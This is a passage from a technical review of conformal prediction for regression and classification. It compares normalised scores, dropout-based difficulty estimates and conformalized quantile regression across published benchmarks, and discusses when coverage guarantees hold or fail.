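where p_t is the label's probability in run t. The fraction equals the label's mean probability plus its variance divided by that mean. Suppose one label has a probability of 0.10 in every run, and another has 0.20 in half of the runs and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.10, but the fraction is 0.10 for the steady label and 0.20 for the other, so their scores are 2.30 and 1.61. The label on which the runs disagree is easier to include.

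Here the score includes the variance but isn't divided by it, and the variance acts on each label separately instead of on the whole input. The search over 16 configurations varied the score along with the dropout rate and network size, so a good result for the search as a whole wouldn't show that the variance helped.

Other studies that combine dropout with label sets use only the average of the runs, as MC-CP does. *ToxLens* (2026), a system that predicts whether molecules are toxic, averages 30 dropout runs and computes one minus the averaged probability. It reports the standard deviation next to each set, but this "does not enter its construction". *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Improved Disease Classification in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that images with higher entropy under dropout got larger conformal sets. We would expect this without any scaling, since flat probabilities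 raise the entropy and enlarge the set. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) treats dropout and conformal prediction as separate methods and compares them on pictures of clothing.

Averaging the runs makes the prediction set reflect some of their disagreement. If one run gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and another gives the reverse, the average is 50% each. With a minimum probability of 20%, either run alone would return one label, but the average returns both. If both runs gave 90% to "cat", the average would still return only "cat". Dividing by the spread as well would count the same disagreement twice.

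EPICSCORE, the method of Cabezas and colleagues that replaces a score with its predicted percentile, also turns into averaging when the outcome is a label. Its score for y becomes the total predicted probability of y and of all the labels that rank at least as high:

s′(x, y) = Σ P(y′ | x, D) over labels y′ with s(x, y′) ≤ s(x, y)

This method is APS without the random share, except that P averages over many versions of the model, while APS uses only one. Starting from one minus the probability or from the cumulative score gives the same result, because both rank the labels in the same order. If the classifier was trained with dropout, averaging its runs approximates P, so another model doesn't need to be fitted on held-out data. As the data grow, the versions of the model converge, and the method approaches APS with correct probabilities.

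Cabezas and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 images this improved size-stratified coverage by 33% over APS. This measure groups inputs by the size of their prediction sets and checks coverage within each group, because a method could otherwise reach its overall target even if its large sets contained the true label too often and its small sets too rarely. Akhavan Attar and colleagues, who report a version of the same measure, warn that it does not reliably measure conditional coverage. The groups depend on the method's own sets, so methods that produce different sets are judged on different groups of images.

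## How much tighter are the intervals?

In regression, the reported effects of scaling range from halving the interval width to widening it considerably. Most studies compared scaling only with unscaled scores, and some with nothing. Fewer tested it against other methods whose interval width depends on the input. The main alternative is conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name.

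### Shifting quantiles instead of scaling a width

The 95% quantile at an input is the value that 95% of outcomes don't exceed. For 90% target coverage, CQR works as follows:

1. Train models to estimate the 5% quantile, lo(x), and the 95% quantile, hi(x).
2. For each calibration example, compute the score max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)).
3. Find the threshold q at the usual rank.
4. For a new input, return the interval from lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q.

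The models learn quantiles by minimizing an asymmetric penalty. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 per unit when the outcome is above the estimate and 0.05 per unit when it is below. The average penalty is lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above the estimate.

The score is positive if the true value lies outside the estimated interval and negative if it lies inside. If the estimated intervals are too wide, q is negative and calibration shrinks them.

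Suppose the estimated intervals for two journeys are 38 to 46 minutes and 30 to 70 minutes, and q is 2. CQR returns 36 to 48 and 28 to 72, so the widths grow from 8 to 12 and from 40 to 44. A normalised score multiplies both widths by the same factor, so if the first grew from 8 to 12, the second would grow from 40 to 60.

CQR therefore needs estimates of roughly the right size, not just the right ratios, which are enough for scaling. If the raw widths were 1 and 4 and q were 5, CQR would return widths of 11 and 14, reducing the ratio between them from 4 to about 1.3. However, CQR can place the two ends of an interval at different distances from the typical outcome, which suits skewed errors.

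### The comparison that favours quantiles

Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 datasets with 20 random splits each. They divided the labels by their average absolute value, so a width of 2 is twice the size of an average label. Average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.4% for every conformal method. The average widths were:

| Model | Plain score | Normalised score | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|
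| Ridge regression | 3.06 | 2.94 | not tested |
| Random forest | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Neural network | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 |

Scaling narrowed the forest's intervals by 19% and the network's by 16%. CQR's intervals were another 23% narrower in both cases, and CQR beat both other methods on 10 of the 11 datasets.

The normalised score had some disadvantages in this test. Its error models were fitted to training errors, which are a poor guide to difficulty. Cross-validation within the training data avoids this problem, although Romano and colleagues describe using training errors as necessary for valid coverage. They also added 1, which is as large as an average label, to every difficulty estimate, and this probably removed much of the scaling. They report that adding 1 worked considerably better than adding nothing, which suggests the estimates were poor. For CQR with forests, they used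 cross-validation to choose quantile levels that gave short intervals.

The choice of data probably helped CQR too. Three of the datasets come from one medical survey and two from one collection of Facebook posts. In the Facebook and blog datasets, the value to predict is the number of comments on a post. A few posts get far more comments than the rest, so a symmetric interval extends further below the prediction than it needs to.

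Adding a division to CQR doesn't seem to narrow the intervals. Sesia and Candès (2019) found in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that CQR's constant shift typically gives narrower intervals than a normalised version by Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb.

### A benchmark where a plain forest often won

*Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) compared more kinds of model on ten datasets, with 50 random splits and a 90% coverage target. Before calibration, dropout intervals covered between 31% and 96% of true values, depending on the dataset. Ensembles of five mean-variance networks covered 88% to nearly 100%, and Gaussian processes covered 78% to 93%. After calibration, average coverage was between 89% and 91% in almost every case.

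The table gives calibrated widths on four of the datasets, in standard deviations of the label:

| Method | Power plant | Crime rates | Blog comments | School tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, plain score | 0.66 | 2.01 | 0.49 | 3.02 |
| Neural network, plain score | 0.75 | 2.02 | 0.58 | 3.10 |
| Quantile network (CQR) | 0.73 | 1.70 | 0.27 | 3.10 |
| Dropout, 50 runs | 0.76 | 1.81 | 0.44 | 3.10 |
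| Dropout with learned variance | 0.74 | 1.60 | far too wide | 3.05 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.73 | 1.65 | far too wide | 3.03 |
| Gaussian process | 0.74 | 2.25 | not run | 3.01 |

No method was best on every dataset. On crime rates, dropout with a learned variance gave intervals 21% narrower than the plain network's. On blog comments, CQR more than halved the width. On school tests, the features predict the scores so poorly that an interval computed without them would be only 3.24 wide, and no method's intervals were much narrower.

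The plain random forest, which gives every input the same interval width, had the narrowest calibrated intervals on five of the ten datasets. On those five, it was usually more accurate than the plain network. On the power-plant data, for example, it explained 95.5% of the variance in the labels, compared with 94.2% for the network. A more accurate model can therefore narrow the intervals more than a good difficulty estimate can.

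However, this benchmark doesn't test normalised scores directly. Dewolf and colleagues describe calibrating intervals by shifting both ends by a constant, as in CQR. The uncalibrated dropout intervals on the power-plant data were only 0.20 wide, so most of the calibrated width came from that constant and was the same for every input. Dropout would therefore be expected to do about as well as the plain network, and it did. Dividing by the dropout spread would have kept the ratios between the widths for different inputs, and might have done better or worse.

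### Small datasets

Kato, Tax and Loog (2023), in *A Review of Nonconformity Measures for Conformal Prediction in Regression*, found too little direct evidence to say which score gives the narrowest intervals. They called for tests with different dataset sizes and with skewed or heavy-tailed noise.

*Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2024) reports experiments on generated datasets of 100 to 1,000 examples, with 80% used for training and 20% for calibration. Each experiment was repeated 100 times. Three of the datasets used the true curve x·sin(x) with a noise level of 0.3. The noise was constant in the first, grew with the size of the label in the second, and was lopsided in the third. A fourth dataset, taken from the CQR paper, combined irregular noise with rare extreme values.

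For the normalised score, they trained a second model of the same kind on the logarithms of the training errors, as in the 2002 method, and added no constant. Coverage was close to the target throughout. The average widths at 90%, over all ten data sizes, were:

| Noise | CQR | Network, plain | Network, normalised | Gaussian process, plain | Gaussian process, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
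| Constant | 2.19 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grows with the label | 4.17 | 4.07 | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.55 |
| Lopsided | 2.62 | 1.46 | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| From the CQR paper | 2.58 | 3.43 | 4.33 | 3.13 | 3.24 |

As expected, scaling narrowed the Gaussian process's intervals when the noise grew with the label, by 13% at 90% target coverage and by 33% at 99%. It widened them in the other cases. CQR's intervals were narrower on the data from its own paper and wider on the other three datasets, but CQR used boosted trees, so part of the difference may come from the model rather than the score.

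At the 90% level with five input features, the normalised intervals were about as wide as the plain ones or slightly wider for all three kinds of noise. On three real datasets, scaling widened the Gaussian process's intervals by 26% for concrete strength, 13% for power-plant output and 6% for aircraft-wing noise. It changed the network's intervals by 5% or less in either direction. Kato and colleagues conclude that no score was consistently best.

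The published 99% widths on the real data are not usable. The plain network's average width on the concrete data falls from 59.6 at 95% to 34.2 at 99%, although a higher target cannot make a conformal interval narrower. Only four of the ten data sizes left at least 99 calibration examples, the minimum for a finite 99% interval. The published averages and standard errors match what you would get by counting the other six sizes as zero width.

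An even smaller test comes from Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026), in *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction*, who used 5, 10, 25 or 50 calibration examples. They predicted people's ages from photographs, using a random forest trained on ages 18 to 50. For new people in that range, the average widths were:

| Calibration examples | Plain score | Localised | CQR | Expected coverage |
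|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.81 | 2.82 | 83% |
| 10 | 3.39 | 3.36 | 3.47 | 91% |
| 25 | 3.39 | 3.34 | 3.44 | 92% |
| 50 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 3.14 | 90% |

The last column is the plain score's expected coverage, calculated from the rank formula. Five calibration examples are too few for a 90% interval, so Ashouritaklimi and colleagues lowered the target. That is why the smallest calibration set appears to give the narrowest intervals. The localised method relies more on calibration examples near the new input and doesn't divide by a difficulty estimate, so its results are only indirect evidence about scaling. Neither adaptive method changed the width by more than about 3%.

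Correcting a bias narrowed the intervals much more. For people over 50, who were absent from the forest's training data, the plain intervals were 7.72 wide with 50 calibration examples and CQR's were 7.24. Measuring each error from the average calibration error, instead of from zero, reduced the width to 2.46. A normalised score can't correct the bias because it doesn't move the centre of the interval.

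### When scaling makes intervals wider

Scaling loses when the difficulty estimate adds more noise than information. We can calculate where this happens for two equally large groups with normal errors. Suppose an ensemble's spread is proportional to the true noise level on average, but we estimate it from only a few normally distributed predictions. Compared with plain scores, the average width at 90% target coverage changes as follows:

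| Noisy group's σ ÷ quiet group's σ | Perfect estimate | Spread of 30 models | Spread of 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | +2% | +22% |
| 1.5 | −2% | +1% | +20% |
| 2 | −6% | −3% | +15% |
| 3 | −14% | −12% | +4% |
| 4 | −20% | −18% | −2% |

Even scaling by a perfect difficulty estimate narrows the intervals by only 6% when one group is twice as noisy as the other. With five models and no added constant, the noise must differ almost fourfold before the scaled intervals are as narrow as the unscaled ones. Real estimates also get some of the ratios wrong, which widens the intervals further.

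Fitting an error model to held-out examples can also leave fewer for training the main model. Dewolf and colleagues found that training on 75% of the available examples instead of 50%, with the rest for calibration, narrowed the intervals by 7% on average. The difference in width can be larger when the pattern is complicated. On a simulated robot arm, a quantile network trained on all the examples happened to cover 91% without calibration, with an average width of 0.86. Training it on half of them and calibrating on the rest gave 90% coverage and an average width of 1.08.

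Very small difficulty estimates widen intervals the most. In the study by Kato and colleagues, the normalised network's intervals had an average width of 110 at 95% target coverage when there were 100 examples and the noise grew with the label. Excluding the 11% of runs with extreme widths reduced the average to 5.1. With only 20 calibration examples, the threshold was the largest score, so one tiny σ̂ was enough to widen every interval in a run.

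Kato and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment when this happens. Adding a constant to σ̂ would address the cause, but they didn't test it.

### What a reported gain measures

Those few extreme runs also determine which method appears better. Over all ten data sizes, the normalised network's average width was 15.2, compared with 5.7 for the plain score. Without the extreme runs, it would have been about 4.7, which is 17% narrower than the plain score. This lower average describes a typical run, but it leaves out the risk of using the method once without checking the result, which the 15.2 includes.

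The median width can exaggerate a gain even without extreme values. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for three quarters of inputs and 4 for the rest. At 90% target coverage, plain intervals are 6.76 wide. Dividing the scores by the true σ gives widths of 3.29 for the less noisy inputs and 13.16 for the noisier ones. The median width falls by 51%, but the mean falls by only 15%, because the median doesn't reflect how much wider the intervals for the noisier inputs have become.

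Widths are comparable only at equal coverage. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tests eight conformal methods on scores from AI models that judge images and text. It places a boosted version of a local score among the best three, with an average width of 3.02 and coverage of 86.3%. If the errors were normally distributed, raising coverage to 90% would require intervals about 11% wider, which could easily change the ranking.

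Intervals may also be shorter because the underlying model predicts better. *PCS-UQ* (2025) reports intervals 10% to 20% shorter than those from plain and normalised scores on 17 datasets, with all methods reaching 90% coverage. But it picked the best model for each conformal method separately, using boosted trees for the plain score and an ensemble trained on resampled data for the normalised one. Differences in interval length between those two scores therefore reflect both the scaling and the change of model.

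Boström and colleagues avoided this problem in their forest study by using the same forest, and so the same predictions, for every score.

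## When does the overall coverage guarantee hold, and what breaks it?

If the data are exchangeable, split conformal prediction reaches its target coverage on average, even with a bad difficulty estimate, as long as the calibration and test scores come from the same rule and that rule was chosen without using the calibration labels. The rule includes everything used to compute a score from an example, namely the prediction model, σ̂, the constant β, the number of dropout runs and any temperature.

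Breaking the condition can push coverage far below the target. Suppose we set σ̂(x) to the error of the calibration example nearest to x. Every calibration example is nearest to itself, so all the calibration scores are 1, and q is 1 for any target. A new interval then contains the truth only if the new error is no larger than the error of its nearest calibration example. If all inputs are equally hard, this happens half the time, so coverage is 50% whether the target is 90% or 99%.

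### Which difficulty estimates meet the condition?

An error model meets the condition if we fit it to errors on examples outside the calibration set. Label spread and distance meet it if the neighbours come from the training set. An ensemble meets it if we finish training all its members before calibration. If we later retrain the models on all the labelled data, including the calibration examples, q no longer applies because we computed it with the old models.

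Monte Carlo dropout gives a slightly different σ̂ each time we compute it. The coverage guarantee still holds if every example gets its own fresh set of random runs, because we then treat calibration and test examples alike. The number of runs can differ between inputs. For example, we can stop once the variance settles down, as MC-CP does, if we apply the same stopping rule to calibration and test examples.

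Using 100 runs for each calibration example but only 20 for each new input saves time but breaks the coverage guarantee. A spread estimated from 20 runs is noisier than one from 100. It is also about 3% smaller on average, mostly because the formula divides by N, the number of runs, and the resulting shrinkage cancels only when N is the same for calibration examples and new inputs. If all inputs are equally hard and both the errors and the runs follow normal distributions, coverage falls to about 88% at a 90% target and about 98.1% at a 99% target, where the miss rate nearly doubles. The opposite mismatch, with 20 runs for calibration and 100 for new inputs, raises coverage to about 92% at a 90% target.

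### Forests that calibrate on out-of-bag predictions

Out-of-bag calibration has a similar mismatch, because it uses fewer trees for each training example than the forest uses for a new input. Boström and colleagues explain that this should make the intervals too wide, because an average over fewer trees has larger errors and the variance among fewer trees tends to be slightly smaller. Both effects make the calibration scores too large, which raises q.

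Their proposed correction makes the new input go through a forest of the same kind:

1. Pick one training example at random.
2. Use only the trees that did not train on it to compute ŷ and σ̂ for the new input.
3. Find the threshold from the scores of the other training examples.

Across the 33 datasets, the average miss rate at 90% target coverage was 9.7% without the correction and 10.0% with it. At 99% target coverage, the rates were 0.9% and 1.0%. The correction hardly changed the average width at 90%, from 0.216 to 0.215, but it made the predictions slightly less accurate because they used only about a third of the trees. The uncorrected version seems good enough for most purposes, since its coverage is only slightly above the target.

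Boström and colleagues present the correction as restoring exchangeability, but they prove only that the new score has the same distribution as the score of the randomly picked example. Exchangeability concerns the joint distribution of all the scores. An asymmetry remains because some of the trees that score the other training examples were trained on the picked example, while none were trained on the new one.

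The proven guarantees for related methods are weaker. The jackknife+ leaves out one training example at a time, fits a model to the rest and records the error on the example left out. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), its coverage is usually close to 1 − α, but the guarantee is only 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) describes 1 − 2α as the best guarantee available without further assumptions. A version for ensembles compares each out-of-bag score with the new example's score from the same models, and *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) adapts it to anomaly detection.

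### How far coverage varies by chance

Even when the condition holds, coverage varies between calibration sets. The Beta distribution from the first section gives these figures at 90% target coverage:

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of coverage | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 85% to 94% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 88% to 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% |
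| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 89.5% to 90.5% |

The figures are the same for every score, so a better σ̂ doesn't make coverage more stable, though it can make the interval widths more stable. A noisy σ̂ produces a few very large scores, and q then depends heavily on how many of them are in the calibration set.

A user who wants at least 90% coverage from their own calibration set, not just on average over calibration sets, can set a target above 90%. For a 95% chance of reaching 90%, the target needs to be about 95% with 100 calibration examples and about 91.6% with 1,000.

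Measured coverage varies more than true coverage because the test set is also a sample. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 1.3 points, so a single result of 88.9% doesn't indicate a fault. Averages over 20 or 50 random splits vary much less, but they don't show how much the result from a single split can vary.

### Choosing settings on the calibration set

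Coverage can fall below the target if we use the calibration set to choose β, the temperature and when to stop training. Keeping the setting with the narrowest intervals favours those whose threshold came out too low by chance. For example, if ten equally good settings have thresholds that vary independently, the narrowest has about 85% coverage on average with 100 calibration examples, instead of 90%. With 1,000 examples, it has about 88.5%.

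Real settings are rarely independent. Ten values of β applied to the same predictions produce thresholds that rise and fall together, so the loss is much smaller. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, measured it for image classifiers by tuning them either on the calibration set or on separate data. They used 2,500 calibration images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points further coverage was from the target when they reused the calibration set:

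| What they tuned | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Two numbers for each label | 1.13 | 6.63 |
| The network's last layer | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| The last layer, keeping the labels in the same order | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Choosing only β on the calibration set should therefore reduce coverage very little, as with choosing one temperature. Fitting a whole error model on that set is more like retraining a layer, so it should reduce coverage more. More calibration data also reduces this loss. When Zeng and colleagues increased the calibration set from 6,000 to 10,000 ImageNet examples, the coverage lost by tuning two numbers per label fell by about half.

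*SpeedCP* (2025) presents another method, which adapts its threshold to different regions of the input space and has two settings to tune. The paper compares tuning them on the full calibration set with using half for tuning and half for calibration, and reports similar set sizes and conditional coverage.

Three of the studies from earlier sections reused their calibration data.

Cortés-Ciriano and Bender used the same 15% of molecules to decide when to stop training, to discard networks whose typical error was 1.2 units or more, and to calibrate. Stopping and discarding both favour networks that happen to do well on those molecules. The calibration errors therefore tend to be too small, and the exact guarantee no longer holds. (One sentence in the paper even has the network training on these molecules, which would be much worse, but the detailed description uses them only to monitor training.)

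Zeng and colleagues derived an upper limit on the loss that also applies to early stopping. For K candidate models and n calibration examples, it is

√(log(2K) / 2n) + 1/√(2n · log(2K))

The dropout networks trained for up to 4,000 passes through the data. If each pass counts as a candidate, the limit on lost coverage is about 8 percentage points for the largest protein dataset (about 780 calibration molecules) and 43 points for the smallest (about 30). The real loss is probably far smaller because networks from neighbouring passes are nearly identical, but the limit doesn't prove this.

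The coverage results don't settle it either. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender summarise them with a squared correlation above 0.99 between the error rate and the confidence level. This doesn't show that coverage matched the target, because a method that fell exactly three percentage points short at every target would have a squared correlation of 1.

Luo and Colombo split their held-out data in two to choose the temperature for entropy reweighting. For each candidate temperature, they computed a threshold on the first part and the average set size on the second, then kept the temperature with the smallest sets. They computed the final threshold from both parts. The labels in the first part had influenced the temperature, so the scoring rule depended on the data used to calibrate it. The second part influenced the temperature only through its inputs, because measuring set size doesn't require the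 true labels. Calibrating on the second part alone would have removed most of the problem, though a strict guarantee needs fresh data.

We would expect tuning only one number to do little harm, and coverage was within about 0.2 percentage points of the target in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and target that they tabulate. The largest exception was AG News, a set of news articles, where coverage was 97.7% at a 99% target, so the sets missed the true label more than twice as often as intended. Plain APS reached 99.1%. Reuse alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 1.3 points, given how little Zeng and colleagues lost by tuning a temperature. The comparison of set sizes on AG News (1.48 labels with entropy reweighting, 2.00 with plain APS) overstates the benefit of entropy reweighting, because its coverage was lower.

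The toxicity predictor *ToxLens* used the same validation molecules to select the best version of the network, fit a temperature and calibrate the prediction sets. The paper states that the exact guarantee therefore doesn't apply, so it calls the results "conformal-style" sets and treats 95% as a target operating level. The share of sets containing a single label ranged from 20% to 100% across 11 kinds of toxicity, but the paper gives no test coverage alongside these figures, so the effect of the reuse on coverage is unknown.

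*ToxLens* has another problem that a separate calibration set wouldn't fix. It assigns whole clusters of similar molecules to training, validation or testing, to stop the network from relying on close relatives of the test molecules. This makes the test more demanding, but it also means that individual validation and test molecules are not exchangeable. A few large clusters can dominate the calibration scores, so 1,000 molecules may be equivalent to far fewer independent examples.

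The standard remedy for reusing the calibration data is a separate split. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021) analyse both options in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*. Their "efficiency first" method uses the calibration data to pick the narrowest of several conformal predictors, which gives the smallest width but only approximate coverage. Their "validity first" method picks on one part of the data and recomputes the threshold on another, which restores the guarantee with close to the smallest width. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) keeps marginal coverage without a separate split by including the test point in the selection along with the calibration data.

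Setting aside 500 of 1,000 calibration examples for tuning raises the standard deviation of coverage from 0.9 to 1.3 points. In practice, this may matter more than the tiny loss from tuning one number without splitting. Tuning β by cross-validation on the training data avoids both problems because it leaves the whole calibration set untouched.

### When new inputs come from a different population

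Everything so far assumes that new examples resemble the calibration examples. If the population changes after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies, even if we split the data carefully.

Scaling can still help with some changes, such as a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose that 90% of new inputs in the earlier two-group example are noisy, instead of half. With plain scores, coverage falls from 90% to 82%, because the noisy group already had only 80% coverage. Dividing by the true σ gives both groups 90% coverage, so overall coverage stays at 90%. More generally, if the normalised scores have the same distribution at every input, changing the mix of inputs does not affect coverage.

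That requires σ̂ to have the right ratios on the new inputs too. σ̂ may well grow on unfamiliar inputs, but not necessarily as much as the errors do. If it doubles while normally distributed errors become four times as large, a 90% interval becomes twice as wide but covers only 59% of outcomes. Similarly, the energy-scaled label sets that grew on unfamiliar images may not have grown enough to maintain coverage.

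Huang, Padarian and colleagues (2025), in *Using Monte Carlo conformal prediction to evaluate the uncertainty*, trained a neural network to predict the clay content of American soils from how they absorb infrared light. They used only soils with less than 40% clay for training and set aside 3,686 soils with more. They kept the calibration data separate from the validation data used to decide when to stop training, which avoids the reuse problem.

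They compared three kinds of 90% interval. One runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 100 dropout runs, without calibration. Another is the plain conformal interval. The third, a version of MC-CP, starts from the dropout percentiles and moves both ends outwards by a constant, as in conformalized quantile regression. Widths are in percentage points of clay:

| Interval | Coverage, familiar soils | Width | Coverage, clay-rich soils | Width |
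|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, uncalibrated | 74% | 5.6 | 11% | 6.9 |
| Plain conformal | 91% | 11.1 | 32% | 11.1 |
| Dropout plus a constant | 91% | 9.1 | 26% | 10.4 |

On familiar soils, the combined method reached its target coverage with intervals 19% narrower than the plain ones. On clay-rich soils, its intervals widened by 15%, while the network's typical error almost tripled, from 3.4 to 9.7 points. The widened intervals were still narrower on average than the plain ones, and they covered fewer soils. Huang and colleagues count the widening as an advantage of the method, but intervals with 26% coverage give the user little protection.

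None of these methods divides by σ̂, so this isn't a direct test of normalised scores. Dividing by the dropout spread would probably have failed too, because the uncalibrated dropout intervals grew by about 24% on clay-rich soils. Scaled intervals would have grown by roughly the same proportion, far less than the errors did.

The test is also unusually hard, because Huang and colleagues defined the unfamiliar soils by their true clay content. A network trained only on soils with up to 40% clay tends to predict less than 40%, so it mostly underestimates the clay content of these soils, and half of any width added to a symmetric interval goes on the wrong side. The infrared spectra of clay-rich soils are also fairly similar to those of other soils, which makes it hard for dropout to detect that they are unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on organic soils, whose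 spectra differ more and whose dropout intervals were about five times as wide as those for familiar soils.

Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee for some changes in population. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat two: a change in how common different inputs are (covariate shift) and a change in how common different labels are (label shift). For covariate shift, the relationship between inputs and labels must stay the same. Each example then gets a weight that says how much more common its input is in the new population than in the old one:

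w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The threshold for a new input is the lowest calibration score at which the examples with that score or lower hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new input's own weight. If the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rank rule. The weighted rule works with any score, including a normalised one.

In the two-group example, noisy inputs go from 50% to 90% of the population, so they get a weight of 1.8 and quiet inputs get 0.2. With plain scores, the threshold rises from 5.13 to about 6.37, and overall coverage returns to 90%. However, the unequal weights make coverage with 1,000 calibration examples vary roughly as much as it would with 610 equally weighted ones.

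In practice we have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. The method also needs calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. If a new input's own weight exceeds a fraction α of the total weight, the interval is infinite. Weighting could not have fixed the clay predictions, because no calibration soil had more than 40% clay. In such cases, the dependable remedy is to collect labelled examples from the population where people will use the model and calibrate on those.

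## Are hard inputs covered as often as easy ones?

Dividing scores by a difficulty estimate σ̂ can give easy and hard inputs the same coverage, but only if the errors have the same distribution shape for every input and σ̂ is proportional to their true scale. Unlike the overall coverage guarantee, equal coverage therefore depends on properties of the data that nobody can fully check.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

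*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Marginal coverage is an average over patients, but each patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them.

Such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method had 90% coverage at every input in every possible population. For any input x and any absurd answer, such as a journey time of 500 minutes, we can imagine a second population that matches the real one except in a tiny range of inputs around x, where every journey takes 500 minutes. If the range is small enough, the labelled examples will almost never include one from it, so the method gets the same data and produces the same output in both populations. It has to include 500 minutes at x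 at least 90% of the time in the second population, so it has to do the same in the real one.

The argument works for any answer, so the expected length of the interval is infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that the method must include each possible answer at each input with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, ignoring the data and returning every answer 90% of the time would do just as well. The result applies when no single input value has a positive probability, as with continuous measurements. If the only input is the day of the week, we can calibrate each day separately.

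### Weaker goals

One compromise is to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however we define the group. A simple way to achieve this is to set the overall target to 99%. If a tenth of the population had a miss rate above 10%, that group alone would push the overall miss rate above 1%. But for normal errors, 99% intervals are 57% wider than 90% ones, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. Intervals can be narrower if we restrict the groups, for example to patients within some distance of a given patient, and they can be narrower still if the groups are fewer and simpler.

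Marginal coverage also limits how many inputs can have high miss rates. If the average miss rate is 10%, at most a fifth of inputs can have a miss rate of 50% or more. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) states this as coverage of at least 1 − α/δ with probability 1 − δ. This guarantee is weak, but we can strengthen it if we know how much coverage varies between inputs. If the standard deviation of coverage were three percentage points, at least 80% of inputs would have coverage of 84% or more, instead of 50% or more. In practice, we have to estimate that variation.

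*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) sets a goal between marginal and conditional coverage by giving high miss rates extra weight. For k = 2, we square the miss rate at each input, average the squares and take the square root. In the earlier two-group example, plain scores missed 0% of quiet cases and 20% of noisy ones. The ordinary average is 10%, but the k = 2 measure is 14%, so plain scores would fail a 10% limit that equal miss rates of 10% would meet.

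### When scaling makes coverage equal

Instead of weakening the goal, we can make an assumption about the data. Suppose every outcome has the form

y = μ(x) + σ(x)ε

where μ(x) is the true average, σ(x) is the noise level and ε is random noise with the same distribution at every input. If we know μ and σ, the normalised score is

|y − μ(x)| / σ(x) = |ε|

The score no longer depends on the input, so it is equally likely to exceed the threshold q whether the input is easy or hard. Dewolf and colleagues prove that coverage is then equal across any groups defined by the inputs, at any target coverage level, as long as the examples are drawn independently. The noise doesn't have to be normal or even symmetric.

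Covering easy and hard inputs equally often doesn't give the shortest intervals on average. For normal noise, Tibshirani and colleagues show that the most efficient score includes an extra log σ̂(x) term, which narrows the intervals in noisy regions and lowers coverage there.

Two kinds of error in the estimates do no harm to equal coverage:

- σ̂ can be wrong by the same factor everywhere, because the factor cancels.
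- The prediction can be off by a fixed multiple of σ(x), because this shifts every scaled error by the same amount.

The second kind still makes the intervals wider. If every prediction is too high by half a standard deviation and the noise is normal, 90% intervals have to be 12% wider.

Predictions that are all off by the same amount are more harmful. If every prediction is too high by 1, the error is a whole standard deviation in the quiet group, where σ is 1, but only a quarter of one in the noisy group, where σ is 4. Dividing the scores by the true σ then gives 85% coverage in the quiet group and 95% in the noisy one. In simulations by Dewolf and colleagues, a shift unrelated to σ also made coverage unequal, while a shift proportional to σ did not. Adding more random noise to σ̂ made coverage more unequal.

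### Noise that changes shape

Even perfect estimates of μ and σ don't guarantee equal coverage if the shape of the noise differs between inputs. Suppose journey times on one route are normally distributed. Another route crosses a drawbridge that is raised half the time, so each journey takes either one standard deviation less than average or one more. Every normalised score on the drawbridge route is 1. If both routes are equally common and the target is 90%, the threshold is 1.28, which covers all the drawbridge journeys but only 80% of the others.

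The drawbridge route is an example of a mixture, a distribution made up of several simpler ones. Dewolf and colleagues expect normalised scores to fail on mixtures unless each component is well modelled and has the same shape after scaling. That is too pessimistic, because their own theorem allows ε to have any distribution, including a mixture. If every route had a drawbridge with the same effect relative to its σ, coverage would be equal across routes. Their test of a mixture doesn't settle this, because its formula, as printed, gives each input a single normal distribution centred one unit above or below μ(x). Scores measured from μ(x) therefore fail because the centre is wrong.

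Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, separate this problem from ordinary estimation error. They show that the gap between the target and the coverage at an input is at most a constant times the sum of three errors. For a normalised score, these are:

- errors in the score itself, which come from ŷ and σ̂
- chance variation in the threshold, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of calibration examples
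- the mismatch between the threshold that the input needs and the one that all inputs share.

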